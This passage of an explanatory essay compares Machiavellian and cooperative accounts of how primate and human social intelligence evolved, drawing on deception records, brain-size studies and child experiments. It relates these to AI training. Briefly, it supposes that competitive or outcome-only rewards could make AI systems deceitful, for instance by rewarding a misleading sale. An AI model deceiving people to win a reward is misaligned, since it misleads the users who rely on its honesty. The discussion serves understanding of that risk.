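# Machiavellian and cooperative accounts of how social intelligence evolved, and what they imply for training AI

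## The dispute and the concepts it rests on

Social intelligence is the ability to deal effectively with other individuals. It includes social reading, which is inferring hidden facts about others from their behaviour, and social influence, which is changing what others believe or do. Monkeys, apes and humans have a good deal of both, and researchers disagree about why. According to the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, the challenge of competing and allying with familiar group-mates drove the evolution of primate intelligence. Proponents of the Vygotskian intelligence hypothesis, named after the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, accept that competition drove primate cognition in general, but hold that cooperation drove what is unique to human cognition, above all shared intentionality. Shared intentionality is the ability and motivation to take part with others in activities with joint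 goals and joint attention.

The dispute is whether social intelligence evolved for outwitting others or for working with them. It matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because developers shape AI systems with rewards and must choose what to reward, such as beating an opponent, making a sale, or reaching a result together with other agents. If rivalry made primates socially clever, competitive training might do the same for machines, and might also make them deceitful. If cooperation was decisive in humans, shared goals might be the better route to social skill, and perhaps the safer one. Both inferences conflate what produces social skill with what determines how an agent uses it. These may differ, since a shrewd judge of people can use that skill to swindle them or to care for them.

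### Theory of mind and its orders

Theory of mind, or mentalizing, is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use these to predict what they will do. Premack and Woodruff (1978), who studied chimpanzees, called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because inferences about them yield predictions of behaviour.

The order of theory of mind is how deeply the attributions of mental states are nested. *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* (Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge, 2017) distinguishes the orders with a story about a brother and sister. Murat puts some chocolate in a drawer and leaves the room. Ayla, who got none, moves it to the toy box. Saying where the chocolate is requires no theory of mind (zero order). A child needs first-order reasoning to work out that Murat will look in the drawer, because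 he did not see Ayla move the chocolate. Most three-year-olds say he will look in the toy box, where the chocolate really is. Children begin to pass such tests at around four.

In the second-order version of the story, Murat passes the window and sees Ayla move the chocolate, but she does not notice him. Children are then asked where Ayla thinks Murat will look. The correct answer is the drawer, because she believes that he believes the chocolate is still there. Children take another one to three years to get this right.

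The wrong answer, "toy box", is ambiguous here, because a child could reach it by thinking only about the chocolate or by thinking about what Murat knows. So the researchers used a version in which the mother later moves the chocolate to the TV stand while both children are away. In this version, "TV stand" indicates zero-order reasoning, "toy box" first-order and "drawer" second-order. The test was given to 72 five- and six-year-olds, and 17% of their answers were correct. Among the wrong answers, 29% were zero-order and 65% were first-order, so most of the children who failed were reasoning about someone's mind, but one level short of what the question required.

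*Game Theory of Mind* (Yoshida, Dolan and Friston, 2008) calls a player "first-order" if they ignore the other player's goals, so its levels are numbered one higher than those in the chocolate story.

### Three kinds of game

Game theory studies situations in which an agent's result also depends on what others do. In a payoff table, the rows are one player's actions, the columns are the other's, and each cell lists the row player's payoff first. These payoffs can include concern for others. In *Games in Normal Form*, Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2008) explain that a "self-interested" agent is merely one with its own view of which states of the world are good, and that this view may include good things happening to someone else. The three examples below are theirs.

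In a competitive game, one side's gain is the other's loss. Such a game is called zero-sum because the two players' payoffs add up to zero whatever the outcome. In matching pennies, for example, each player shows one side of a coin. Player 1 takes both coins if the sides match, and player 2 takes them if they differ.

| Matching pennies | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
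| **Player 1: tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In a common-payoff game all players get the same reward, and their only difficulty is to coordinate. Two drivers approaching each other in a country without traffic rules are in this position.

| Choosing a side of the road | Driver 2: left | Driver 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1: left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Driver 1: right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Predicting the other player helps in both matching pennies and driving. Being predictable loses a player money in matching pennies but helps a driver avoid crashes.

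In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly overlap. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which police question two suspects in separate rooms. Each suspect can cooperate with the other by staying silent or defect by confessing. The payoffs are years in jail, counted as negative numbers.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Suspect 2: cooperate | Suspect 2: defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Suspect 1: cooperate** | −1, −1 | −4, 0 |
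| **Suspect 1: defect** | 0, −4 | −3, −3 |

If suspect 2 cooperates, suspect 1 does better by defecting (0 instead of −1). If suspect 2 defects, suspect 1 again does better by defecting (−3 instead of −4). The same is true for suspect 2, so two rational players both defect and get three years each, although they would have got one year each if both had stayed silent. Any game has this structure if a player does best by exploiting a cooperator, second best under mutual cooperation, third best under mutual defection and worst when exploited. Talking beforehand does not change the result of a single round. Cooperation can become rational when the same players meet repeatedly with no known last round, because they can then cooperate conditionally, meaning only with partners they judge to be cooperative.

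Most social life mixes cooperation and competition. Even zero-sum games allow cooperation when there are more than two players, because two of them can join forces against a third. *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* (Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) makes the same point about teams. In robot football, all members of a team receive the same reward, so the game is common-payoff within a team and competitive between teams. Hidden-role games such as Werewolf are more complicated because some players conceal which side they are on.

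Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo also define competitive social intelligence as the ability to perform well when other agents compete for the same rewards, and cooperative social intelligence as the ability to perform well when agents share rewards. By this standard, a generous, outgoing agent that achieves little is sociable but not socially intelligent. These definitions suit a comparison of training methods because they distinguish skill from niceness, though the two computer scientists leave open how cleanly the competitive and cooperative kinds can be separated.

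### Function and motive

A trait's ultimate function is the benefit to individuals or their kin that led natural selection to favour it. A proximate motive is what moves an individual to act at a given moment, and it can differ completely from the ultimate function. *Putting the Altruism Back into Altruism* (de Waal, 2008) gives the example of sex, which evolved because it leads to offspring. Yet animals, as far as anyone knows, are unaware of the connection, and humans much of the time have no offspring in mind. De Waal uses the term motivational autonomy to mean that once a behaviour has evolved, its motive can become independent of its function.

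Biologists use motivational words to describe effects, which can cause confusion. They call an act altruistic if it benefits another and harms the actor, whatever the actor intended. A honeybee that dies stinging an intruder is the textbook example, though it is more likely to be in an aggressive state than a kind one. Scott-Phillips and colleagues, in *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences*, list the evolution of cooperation among the fields where writers have confused proximate and ultimate explanations. Haig (2013), in *Proximate and ultimate causes*, recommends dropping the term "ultimate cause" because some biologists use it to mean a trait's history and others its adaptive function. The term "ultimate function" avoids that ambiguity.

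The name "Machiavellian intelligence" causes this sort of trouble. Richard Byrne, the primatologist who introduced it with Andrew Whiten in 1988, insists that the hypothesis is not about nasty behaviour. It applies to friendship, reconciliation, alliances and support for kin as much as to tactical deception. Tactical deception is normal behaviour used where another individual is likely to misread it, to the actor's advantage. Byrne writes in *Machiavellian Intelligence retrospective* (2018), "The ultimate benefits are selfish; the proximate means may be altruistic, or not." Old World monkeys, for instance, groom unrelated companions who later come to their aid in fights. The function of the grooming is to secure an ally, but the monkey may groom its companion simply because it likes it.

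Machiavellianism, by contrast, is a human personality trait, which the psychologists Richard Christie and Florence Geis described in 1970. Byrne characterises it as an ability to detach from conventional morality and emotion in order to deceive and manipulate people better. The trait varies from person to person, whereas the hypothesis is about selection pressures on a lineage, so a species could owe its intelligence to Machiavellian selection and still contain few Machiavellian individuals. Byrne also dislikes "social intelligence" as a name for the hypothesis, because the milder phrase hides the selfish benefit on which the theory depends.

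### How developers train AI systems

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the agent to make the actions that led to reward more likely. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo note that experimenters use the same arrangement when they give an animal food for solving a task.

An outcome reward is a training signal that depends only on the final result, such as winning a game or making a sale. Arslan and colleagues describe a childhood equivalent, in which a small child hides behind a curtain with both feet showing and the only feedback is that the seeker finds the child at once. Because such a signal carries no information about method, an honest sale and a misleading one earn the same reward unless the designer adds something that tells them apart. Natural selection likewise acts only on the effects of behaviour, not on the motive behind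 it. The parallel is loose, because selection acts on populations over many generations, whereas training alters a single network directly and a developer can change the reward quickly.

Self-play is training in which a system learns by playing against or alongside copies of itself. The copies improve as the learner does, so it keeps meeting players of its own strength. Whether it learns to compete or cooperate with them depends on the payoffs.

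Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model. Large language models first learn to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, which makes them knowledgeable but hard to use. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, completing a sentence about who was the American president in 2006. It names George W. Bush, then produces text about internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Developers use several methods to turn such a model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of instructions and good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores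 highly. A newer method rewards answers that a program can verify, as in mathematics.

This history complicates any experiment in which researchers train a language model on a game. The model already has habits learned from human writing, and usually from human approval as well, so its behavior afterwards may not come from the game.

### Capability and disposition

A capability is what a system can do. A disposition, which many researchers call a propensity, is what it tends to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the difference a mathematical form. They begin with a standard model from educational testing, in which the probability that a test-taker of ability θ solves a problem of difficulty b is

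P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a is a positive number that sets how sharply success rises around b. More ability never hurts. With a disposition, too much can be as bad as too little. The researchers therefore multiply two such curves, one that rises at a lower limit and one that falls at an upper limit, and rescale the product so that success is certain at the midpoint between them.

Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 (worth $15 on average) and a 1% chance of $500 (worth $5 on average). A reckless agent takes the 1% chance and an overcautious one takes the certain $10. Both do worse on average than a moderately cautious agent, who takes the 50% chance, even if all three are equally good at arithmetic.

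The same reasoning applies to social tests. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues observe that an AI system with strong communication skills and little tendency to manipulate may do poorly at persuasion, so a low score does not prove a lack of skill. In their experiments, capability and disposition together predicted performance better than either did alone. The four dispositions they measured were a preference for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion and a readiness to answer beyond one's knowledge. The results are good support for the distinction in general, but the experiments did not measure dispositions to cooperate or deceive.

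Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, extend the method to 28 dispositions, including Machiavellianism (the personality trait), cooperativeness (a preference for joint outcomes) and competitiveness (a preference for relative advantage). Cooperativeness and competitiveness are measured on separate scales, so an agent can be high on both, as good team players are, or low on both. Training that makes a system more competitive therefore need not make it less cooperative. The published check tests only whether a language model can read each test item and recover the range of disposition levels the item's author intended. The model came within one level at both ends of the range for 83% of items and matched exactly for about 31%. The check produced no disposition scores for any AI system. The European Union's code of practice for AI nonetheless requires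 providers to examine their models' propensities as well as their capabilities, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

It can be hard to tell from behaviour alone whether cooperation comes from social skill or from a cooperative disposition. Yoshida and colleagues simulated a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can each catch a rabbit alone but need each other to catch a more valuable stag. Players who ignored each other's goals ended up hunting rabbits, and players with deeper models of each other hunted the stag. But players with no such models cooperated in the same way when the researchers changed their payoffs so that each valued the other's gain. An observer who saw only the hunting could not tell which kind of player was cooperating. The difference might show if one hunter could take a better prize by abandoning the other. This is why transfer matters so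 much in experiments on AI. Transfer is the appearance of a trained skill or disposition in situations that were not part of training, and the skill may transfer without the disposition.

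## The case that rivalry made primates socially intelligent

Until the 1980s, most researchers assumed that intelligence had evolved to deal with the physical world, for instance to find food, remember safe places and notice signs of danger. In accounts of human evolution, this idea was called "Man the tool maker". On this view, complex societies were a by-product of brains that had grown to solve technical problems.

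Byrne recounts in his retrospective how a few people came to doubt this. In 1953 Michael Chance and Allan Mead, impressed by the way male baboons manoeuvred around one another, suggested that social challenges might select for greater intelligence in general. In 1966 Alison Jolly noted that the lemurs she studied were highly social yet seemed inept with objects, so technical intelligence could hardly be what made complex societies possible. She proposed that social life had instead led to intelligence. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey reached a similar view in 1976 from laboratory work. Captive monkeys were good at working experimenters' gadgets, but the only things he could see in their natural surroundings that were comparably difficult to deal with were other monkeys.

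Byrne and Whiten reprinted these papers alongside newer studies in their 1988 book *Machiavellian Intelligence*. The name followed de Waal, who had used quotations from Machiavelli to explain how chimpanzees choose their allies. *Celebrating the Continued Importance of "Machiavellian Intelligence" Thirty Years On* (Hopper, van de Waal and Caldwell, 2018) lists three claims that Byrne and Whiten drew from Humphrey's essay: that animals in complex societies have evolved cognitive adaptations for coping with them, that social complexity selects for general intelligence, and that it selects for social cognition specifically. Defenders and critics have sometimes argued about different claims.

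### The arms race

According to the hypothesis, social intelligence evolved through an arms race within a species. Monkeys live in groups mainly for protection from predators, but they then compete for food and mates, year after year, with companions they know individually. The strongest can win by force, but a weaker animal can still do well if it knows who is related to whom, whose friends are within earshot and who isn't watching. Individuals that are good at this leave more offspring, and if the ability is partly heritable, the next generation is slightly better at it on average.

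Social problems, unlike physical ones such as cracking nuts, get harder as the population gets better at solving them. When all the monkeys become shrewder, rivals are harder to outwit, so an ability that once gave an advantage becomes average and the next improvement gives an advantage again. Humphrey compared the process to a ratchet. It should stop only when the constant energy demands of a bigger brain outweigh the benefits of being shrewder.

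*Tactical deception in primates* (Whiten and Byrne, 1988) describes an episode that shows what one round of such a race might look like. A chimpanzee was alone at a feeding site when a metal box of bananas opened, just as another chimpanzee appeared at the edge of the clearing. The first quickly closed the box, walked off a few metres and sat down as if nothing had happened. The second left, but once out of sight he hid behind a tree and watched. When the first chimpanzee opened the box again, he came out, displaced him and ate the bananas. Concealment that might have worked on a naive rival failed against this suspicious one. Nobody can tell from the episode whether the second chimpanzee thought anything as elaborate as "he wants me to believe the box is empty", which would be second-order theory of mind.

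The argument also requires that socially skilled primates have more offspring, and there is some evidence that they do. *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* (Dunbar and Shultz, 2017) cites studies of baboons in which females with more social partners lived longer and were more fertile. These females were good at making friends, but the studies do not show that they outwitted anyone.

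### The catalogue of deceptions

Deception became the best-known evidence for the hypothesis, but it is difficult to study. Monkeys that live together for years soon learn to ignore one that keeps giving false alarms, so deception has to be rare to work. A single researcher might see a few cases in a career and be too embarrassed to publish them. Whiten and Byrne therefore sent a questionnaire to 115 primatologists. They kept all 75 candidate records they received, added the few they could find in print, and sorted the deceptions into 13 kinds under five headings: concealment, distraction, creating a false image, using a third animal as a tool, and deflecting a threat onto a scapegoat.

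One of their own records describes a young baboon and an adult female who was feeding at a patch of loosened turf. The youngster approached her and screamed, although she had not threatened it. The group's only adult male came running, the female retreated and the youngster ate. The same thing happened twice more within minutes, and the third time the male chased the female for 20 metres and lunged as if to bite her. In Byrne's retrospective, the scream instead brings the youngster's high-ranking mother. The young baboon screamed only when possible helpers were close by but out of sight, so they could not see that nobody had attacked it.

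In another record, a female hamadryas baboon took 20 minutes to shift about two metres, until she was sitting behind a low rock. There she groomed a young male, which the leader of her unit would often not have tolerated. From where he rested, the leader could see her tail, her back and the top of her head, but not her hands or the young male. Whiten and Byrne point out that she cannot have been following a simple rule such as "move until I cannot see him", because her position fitted what he could see.

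The records were spread very unevenly across the primates, and so were the questionnaires.

| Primates | Researchers asked | Kinds of deception recorded (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Baboons, macaques and their relatives | 59 | 13 |
| Chimpanzees | 12 | 9 |
| Gorillas | 10 | 2 |
| Howler monkeys, sakis and their relatives | 3 | 2 |
| Lemurs and other prosimians | 7 | 0 |
| Marmosets and tamarins | 7 | 0 |
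| Leaf-eating colobine monkeys | 6 | 0 |
| Gibbons | 5 | 0 |
| Orangutans | 2 | 0 |

Baboons, macaques and their relatives supplied every kind of deception, as expected given that more than half of the researchers studied these monkeys. The gap between chimpanzees and gorillas may exist because chimpanzees are cleverer, but Whiten and Byrne also suggest that a gorilla living in a small, stable family has little chance to get away with deceit and little to gain from it. All the chimpanzee examples also came from captive animals or from wild ones that researchers fed, which are easier to watch closely. In a later paper, *Cognitive Evolution in Primates* (1992), Byrne and Whiten adjusted for how much attention each group had received. Baboons and especially chimpanzees still had disproportionately high levels of deception, and lemurs and their close relatives still had none.

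These reports are anecdotes, and Thomas, in *Misdescription and misuse of anecdotes and mental state concepts*, a commentary published with the 1988 paper, considered such data unacceptable in a behavioural science. In one case he discussed, a baboon that was being chased suddenly stared at the horizon, as baboons do when they spot a predator. Its pursuer stopped to look and never resumed the chase. Thomas noted that the baboon might have seen something the observers missed, or mistaken a rock for a predator. In either case, it would not have been deceiving its pursuer. He also complained that many descriptions assumed the conclusion. One contributor had written that female baboons "pretend" to be interested in grooming a mother when they really want to touch her infant, but the observation was only that a female grooms a mother and then touches the infant.

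Whiten and Byrne agreed that a single anecdote could not settle anything, so they relied on repeated reports. If independent observers report the same trick, it is unlikely to be a coincidence. One contributor had seen more than 50 cases in 27 years of Japanese macaques deflecting a threat by attacking a bystander. But repetition does not resolve Thomas's other complaint, because many observers can read the same intention into the same act.

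Byrne later argued that most of the records can be explained without theory of mind. A young monkey might scream once in real fright, end up with the food, and scream again next time. To learn a trick like that within a few trials, an animal needs a good memory and detailed knowledge of who will defend whom, but it doesn't need to understand what the other animal is thinking.

Experiments and systematic observation have since produced better evidence, and much of it fits this modest reading. *Can monkeys mislead* (Akst, 2009) describes one of the few experimental studies of the subject, in which capuchin monkeys gave false predator alarms that sent higher-ranking animals running from food. Overduin-de Vries, Spruijt and colleagues (2015), in *Tactical deception to hide sexual behaviour*, tested whether macaques hide their matings from the dominant male. They put opaque screens into the enclosures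 of two groups of rhesus macaques and two of long-tailed macaques. Of the 965 sexual interactions they recorded between females and lower-ranking males, only 14 took place near a screen, and in eight of those the couple was on the side the dominant male could see. Rhesus couples did keep farther away from him than usual, but an animal could learn to do that simply because matings near him tend to end badly.

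### Brains, deception and group size

Byrne and Nadia Corp used the catalogue in *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates* (2004) to compare the rate of deception with the size of the neocortex, the part of the brain most enlarged in monkeys and apes. Their sample was 18 species from all the main branches of the primates, according to National Geographic's *Machiavellian Monkeys*. After they controlled for how much each species had been studied, neocortex volume predicted the deception rate well, while the size of the rest of the brain did not. Byrne said in the University of St Andrews' *Monkeying around* (2004) that the special features of the human brain might also have originated in the jostling of monkeys and apes within their groups.

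The data only weakly support this conclusion. The deception rates came from the anecdotes, and a correlation cannot show whether deceit favoured bigger brains or whether bigger brains evolved for another reason and made deceit possible. *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* (McNally and Jackson, 2013) also found that, in 24 species, neocortex size no longer had a significant effect on deception once the analysis included how many ways each species cooperates. In the 2004 study, the size of a species' social group did not predict deception, which is a difficulty for the account because group size is the usual measure of how socially demanding an animal's life is.

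The more famous evidence concerns group size. Robin Dunbar's social brain hypothesis is that primates need big brains to hold together large, bonded groups. According to Dunbar and Shultz, group size across primate species correlates with the volume of the skull, the whole brain, the neocortex and the frontal lobes. The correlation holds with and without a correction for common ancestry. Individual humans and macaques with larger social networks also have larger volumes in certain frontal and temporal regions of the brain.

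These correlations are much better evidence that primate intelligence had a social origin than that rivalry produced it. Large groups contain more competitors, but they also take more work to hold together. Dunbar and Shultz give the example of hoofed mammals, whose herds break up because some animals need to keep feeding when others want to rest. Primates in a stable group have to suppress such impulses and give way to one another. Outside monkeys and apes, brain size does not increase steadily with group size. Among other mammals and birds, the species with large brains are the pair-bonded ones, in which an animal has one partner to coordinate with.

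Dunbar and Shultz go further and reject the Machiavellian hypothesis as an explanation of primate brains. They question why any animal would stay in a group if its members exploit it. Loose herds offer many chances to exploit others, so under the hypothesis, hoofed animals that gather on rich pasture should be Machiavellian and large-brained, but they are not. Exploitation also tends to break groups apart unless something else keeps them together.

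The objection is a good one against the claim that exploitation caused primates to live in groups, but Humphrey never claimed that. He assumed that animals had formed groups for other reasons, such as safety from predators, and argued that intelligence then evolved to deal with the consequences. The danger from predators would also keep an exploited monkey from leaving. Byrne replies to the point about herds that only lasting relationships between animals that know each other create the kind of complexity he and Whiten had in mind, and herds have few such relationships. The hypothesis survives, but it needs a separate explanation of why primates live in groups.

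A different objection is that diet, rather than social life, may explain why some primates have larger brains. DeCasien, Williams and Higham reported in 2017 that diet predicts primates' relative brain size better than sociality does, and that fruit-eaters have larger brains for their bodies than leaf-eaters. Fruit is patchy and ripens at different times, so finding it may take more brainpower than finding leaves. In the same year, Powell, Isler and Barton questioned the link between brain size and group size, and instead found links with diet, activity and home range size.

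Byrne answers that relative brain size is the wrong measure. Researchers calculate it by dividing an animal's brain size by the size expected for its body. Two species with expected brain sizes of 20 and 200 grams get the same score if both have brains 50% larger than expected, even though one has 10 extra grams of brain and the other has 100. The absolute amount should matter more for computing power, and absolute brain size does correlate with group size in primates. Byrne argues that relative size is better understood as a measure of how hard the brain is for the body to sustain, which would explain why it tracks diet.

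Dunbar and Shultz, in *Four errors and a fallacy* (2023), object to entering diet and group size into one analysis to see which better predicts brain size, because this assumes that the two are rival causes. Larger groups may select for larger brains, which then need a richer diet to sustain them. Diet would then correlate with brain size, perhaps very closely, without having driven its evolution.

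They add that group living is itself a way of solving ecological problems, above all predation, and support this with the standard formula for lifetime reproductive success:

LRS = Σ lₓbₓ

Here lₓ is the probability of surviving to age x, bₓ is the birth rate at that age, and the sum runs over a lifetime. Those who think food drove brain evolution are in effect assuming that b matters more, while those who favour social life are assuming that l does. For large, slowly reproducing animals such as apes, differences in survival seem to affect fitness more than differences in birth rate. For example, chimpanzees could find enough to eat in the forests south of the Congo River but do not live there, apparently because the area has both lions and leopards.

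These replies show that the diet findings are compatible with a social origin, but don't establish one. Dunbar and Shultz count 18 ways that three variables can be causally related, and nearly all the evidence is correlational. They cite two analyses that compare possible causal pathways, one of them their own, and conclude from both that social factors mainly drove brain size, with technical skill as a useful by-product. But none of this work can distinguish a brain that evolved for beating group-mates from one that evolved for getting along with them.

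### Chimpanzees competing for food

Experiments on live animals come closer to answering that question. In 2000 Brian Hare, Josep Call, Michael Tomasello and a colleague set up contests over food between a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee. The two faced each other across a room containing two pieces of food. Both could see one piece, but a barrier hid the other from the dominant. The subordinate, which would probably lose an open contest, tended to go for the piece that only it could see. A follow-up in 2001 varied what the dominant had seen earlier. Subordinates were more willing to go for food when the dominant had not watched a person hide it or move it. They seemed to consider what the rival knew as well as what it could see at the time.

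In 2004, Hare and Tomasello compared rivalry with help. Chimpanzees had to work out which container held food. In the cooperative version, a person pointed to the right container to help them. In the competitive version, a person reached for it as if to take the food. The chimpanzees did better in the competitive version, although the person's arm extended towards the right container in both.

This is the most direct evidence for the Machiavellian side. If chimpanzees show their social skills most readily against rivals, it is reasonable to suspect that the skills evolved for that use. But the chimpanzees may have failed the cooperative version because chimpanzees don't normally point out food for one another. A hand reaching for food reveals a goal, but a pointing finger makes sense only to someone who expects to be helped. The failure would then be better evidence of what chimpanzees expect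 than of what made them clever. It is also risky to infer the origin of an ability from the situation in which it works best today.

Chimpanzees also use some of the same understanding in friendlier ways. Bettle and Rosati, in *The primate origins of human social cognition*, describe experiments in which chimpanzees handed humans and other chimpanzees objects that the recipients wanted but could not reach. This requires recognising what someone else is trying to get. Chimpanzees are also more patient with a person who clumsily fails to give them food than with one who teasingly withholds it.

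Researchers still dispute how far the apes' abilities extend to outright deception. *In what sense are dogs special?*, a review comparing dogs with other animals, judges the experimental evidence for deception in chimpanzees to be weak, but accepts that chimpanzees seem to conceal food from rivals. Overduin-de Vries and colleagues distinguish between learned tricks, deception that takes account of what others can see, and deception that aims to change what others know. They credit apes and ravens with the last of these, but most monkeys with only learned tricks.

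That difference between apes and monkeys is a serious problem for the hypothesis. Researchers increasingly accept that all the great apes have some theory of mind, along with a few crows and parrots. But many monkeys live in larger groups than any ape, and most crows and parrots live in pairs. If competition with many companions produced theory of mind, it should be more developed in monkeys than in apes, crows or parrots.

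Some researchers reply that the number of companions is a poor measure of how demanding social life is. Chimpanzee communities split into small parties and merge again, so a chimpanzee has to keep track of relationships among animals it may not have seen for days. Byrne is unconvinced, because spider monkeys also live this way and have shown no sign of mentalizing, while gorillas live in close-knit groups and appear to understand others about as well as the other apes do. He notes that one could just as well have predicted that mentalizing would be most useful in groups whose members are always together.

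Byrne suspects that the apes' advantage came from learning to prepare difficult foods. Great apes do this in long sequences of actions, using each hand for a different job, and they learn the sequences partly by watching others. An animal that can break a companion's actions into steps and see what they lead to can use the same ability to understand social behaviour. On this account, mentalizing in apes began as a by-product of learning to prepare food, and rivalry may have had little to do with it.

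Byrne, one of the founders of the Machiavellian hypothesis, no longer considers it tenable as a complete explanation of why animals differ in intelligence. Across 61 species of woodpecker, those that live in groups have smaller brains for their size than solitary ones, which counts against the hypothesis. Australian magpies support it, since birds from larger groups learn better and the better learners have more offspring. Byrne does not think anyone has shown social life to be unimportant. In his view, nobody can reliably measure how hard a problem is for an animal, so nobody can compare how hard it is to deal with a rival and to open a nut.

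### Friends as a Machiavellian problem

The Machiavellian hypothesis covers cooperation as well as rivalry, and the evidence for rivalry would look even weaker if it didn't. Hopper and colleagues say it is a common misconception that the hypothesis is only about rivalry, and they blame this partly on the fame of the deception studies. As Byrne reads him, Machiavelli advised a prince to be friendly, cooperative and generous for as long as it benefited him. Similarly, when two monkeys that rely on each other have fought, one usually makes a friendly approach soon afterwards and the relationship recovers. Monkeys also remember alliances when they take revenge. If a high-ranking animal attacks a monkey's relative, the monkey may attack a lower-ranking relative of the attacker.

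To do any of this, or to deceive its companions, an animal must recognise them, know their ranks and kin, and remember who has helped whom. De Waal watched a female chimpanzee called Puist hold out her hand to an opponent after a fight, in the usual gesture of reconciliation, and grab the opponent's hand when she took it. The trick depends on most such offers being sincere. Low-ranking chimpanzees came to mistrust Puist as a result of it.

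On Byrne's broad reading, primates evolved skill at living among individuals whose interests partly overlap with their own. In game theory terms, life in a primate group is a mixed-motive game repeated for years with the same players, unlike a zero-sum game such as matching pennies. The broad reading describes how monkeys live more accurately, but it is also harder to test. If both friendship and treachery count in favour of the hypothesis, evidence that primates cooperate well cannot count against it. Evidence that could distinguish the Machiavellian and cooperative accounts, such as the comparison of pointing and reaching, is relevant only to the narrow claim that outwitting rivals was what mattered.

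Selfish benefit also doesn't distinguish the Machiavellian account from the cooperative one, since early humans who worked together presumably gained by it too. The remaining difference is in how cooperating partners think of their goal. A monkey can groom an ally and later receive its help while each pursues its own ends. Shared intentionality requires partners to treat the goal as a joint one, and proponents of the Vygotskian hypothesis doubt that any monkey or ape does so.

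## The case that cooperation made human social cognition

The psychologist Michael Tomasello, who helped to run the chimpanzee food contests, used to think that humans owe their culture to a unique ability to understand other people's intentions. But experiments showed that apes also understand a good deal about what others see and want, yet they have nothing like human culture. In *Understanding and sharing intentions*, Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues (2005) concluded that humans must have something more, and proposed shared intentionality, the ability and desire to pursue goals jointly.

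Moll and Tomasello (2007), in *Cooperation and human cognition*, adapt three conditions for joint activity from the philosopher Michael Bratman. The partners must be committed to a shared goal, take complementary roles, and be willing to help each other with those roles if necessary.

According to Tomasello and colleagues, two lines of development come together in children at around the first birthday. One is an understanding of goals and perceptions, which the great apes also have. The other is a desire to share emotions and experiences, which they consider uniquely human. In *Shared intentionality*, Tomasello and Carpenter (2007) attribute the first line to competition over food and mates, citing the Machiavellian hypothesis.

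The Vygotskian hypothesis is therefore compatible with a Machiavellian account of monkeys. Moll and Tomasello argue that Humphrey and Vygotsky could both be right, because Humphrey was writing mostly about nonhuman primates and Vygotsky mostly about human children. Evidence that baboons deceive one another, or that chimpanzees perform best when competing, fits the hypothesis, but evidence that apes share goals and attention much as children do would count against it.

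Moll and Tomasello claim that cooperation selected for the special features of human thought during evolution, and that taking part in shared activities builds new ways of thinking in each child. Vygotsky himself was concerned mainly with childhood. Most of the evidence comes from comparing living children and apes, which can show how they differ but not why the difference evolved.

### How sharing changes a skill

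Tomasello and Carpenter argue that shared intentionality did not create totally new skills. It transformed four that apes already had.

| What chimpanzees do | What children of one or two also do |
|---|---|
| Gaze following: look where someone else is looking | Joint attention: look at something together, both knowing that they are doing so |
| Social manipulation: gesture to get others to do things | Cooperative communication: gesture to inform others or share an interest |
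| Group activity: pursue one's own goal while adjusting to others | Collaboration: commit to a joint goal and a joint plan |
| Social learning: pick up information from others who may not know it | Instructed learning: learn from demonstrations made for one's benefit |

Joint attention matters most to the theory because it gives two people common ground. In one experiment that Moll and Tomasello describe, an 18-month-old and an adult were putting toys away in a basket. When the adult pointed to a ring-shaped toy, the infant put it in the basket. If the two had been stacking rings on a post instead, the infant responded to the same gesture by putting the ring on the post. If a second adult walked in during the tidying and pointed in the same way, infants did not put the ring in the basket. They apparently took into account what they and the person pointing had been doing together.

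Sharing attention also seems to help infants keep track of what other people know. In experiments by Moll and colleagues, infants of 14 and 18 months got to know three toys, while an adult saw only two of them. The adult then looked at all three, became excited and asked for one without indicating which. The infants handed over the toy that was new to the adult, but only if they had played with the other two together with that adult. If they had just watched the adult handle those toys alone, they could not tell which one was new. Moll and Tomasello conclude that looking at things together with others is how children first grasp that people can see the same thing differently. A simpler possibility is that infants pay more attention to an adult who is playing with them. In that case, joint play would improve their performance without having created the ability.

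Apes and infants differ more clearly in how they point. Apes that have lived with humans learn to point at food they cannot reach, and some orangutans point to where a person can find a tool. When Moll and Tomasello were writing, nobody had reliably documented one ape pointing for another, and they knew of no case of an ape pointing merely to share an interest or to be helpful. Human infants do both at about 12 months. They will point out an object an adult is searching for, even if they gain nothing by it.

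When chimpanzees fail to find hidden food that a person is pointing to, they still look where the finger is pointing, but they see only a useless bucket. To understand the gesture, a chimpanzee would have to work out that the person wants it to know something, which is second-order theory of mind, as defined earlier.

### Hunting, playing and helping

Groups of chimpanzees in the Taï forest in Ivory Coast hunt monkeys in the trees. Christophe Boesch and his colleagues, who have watched many of these hunts, describe a driver that chases the prey, blockers that cut off its escape and an ambusher that waits ahead. Moll and Tomasello doubt that the chimpanzees have a joint plan. Each animal might instead take the best position still free, and observers would see the same hunt. The simulated stag hunters described earlier posed a similar problem, since very different players ended up behaving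 identically.

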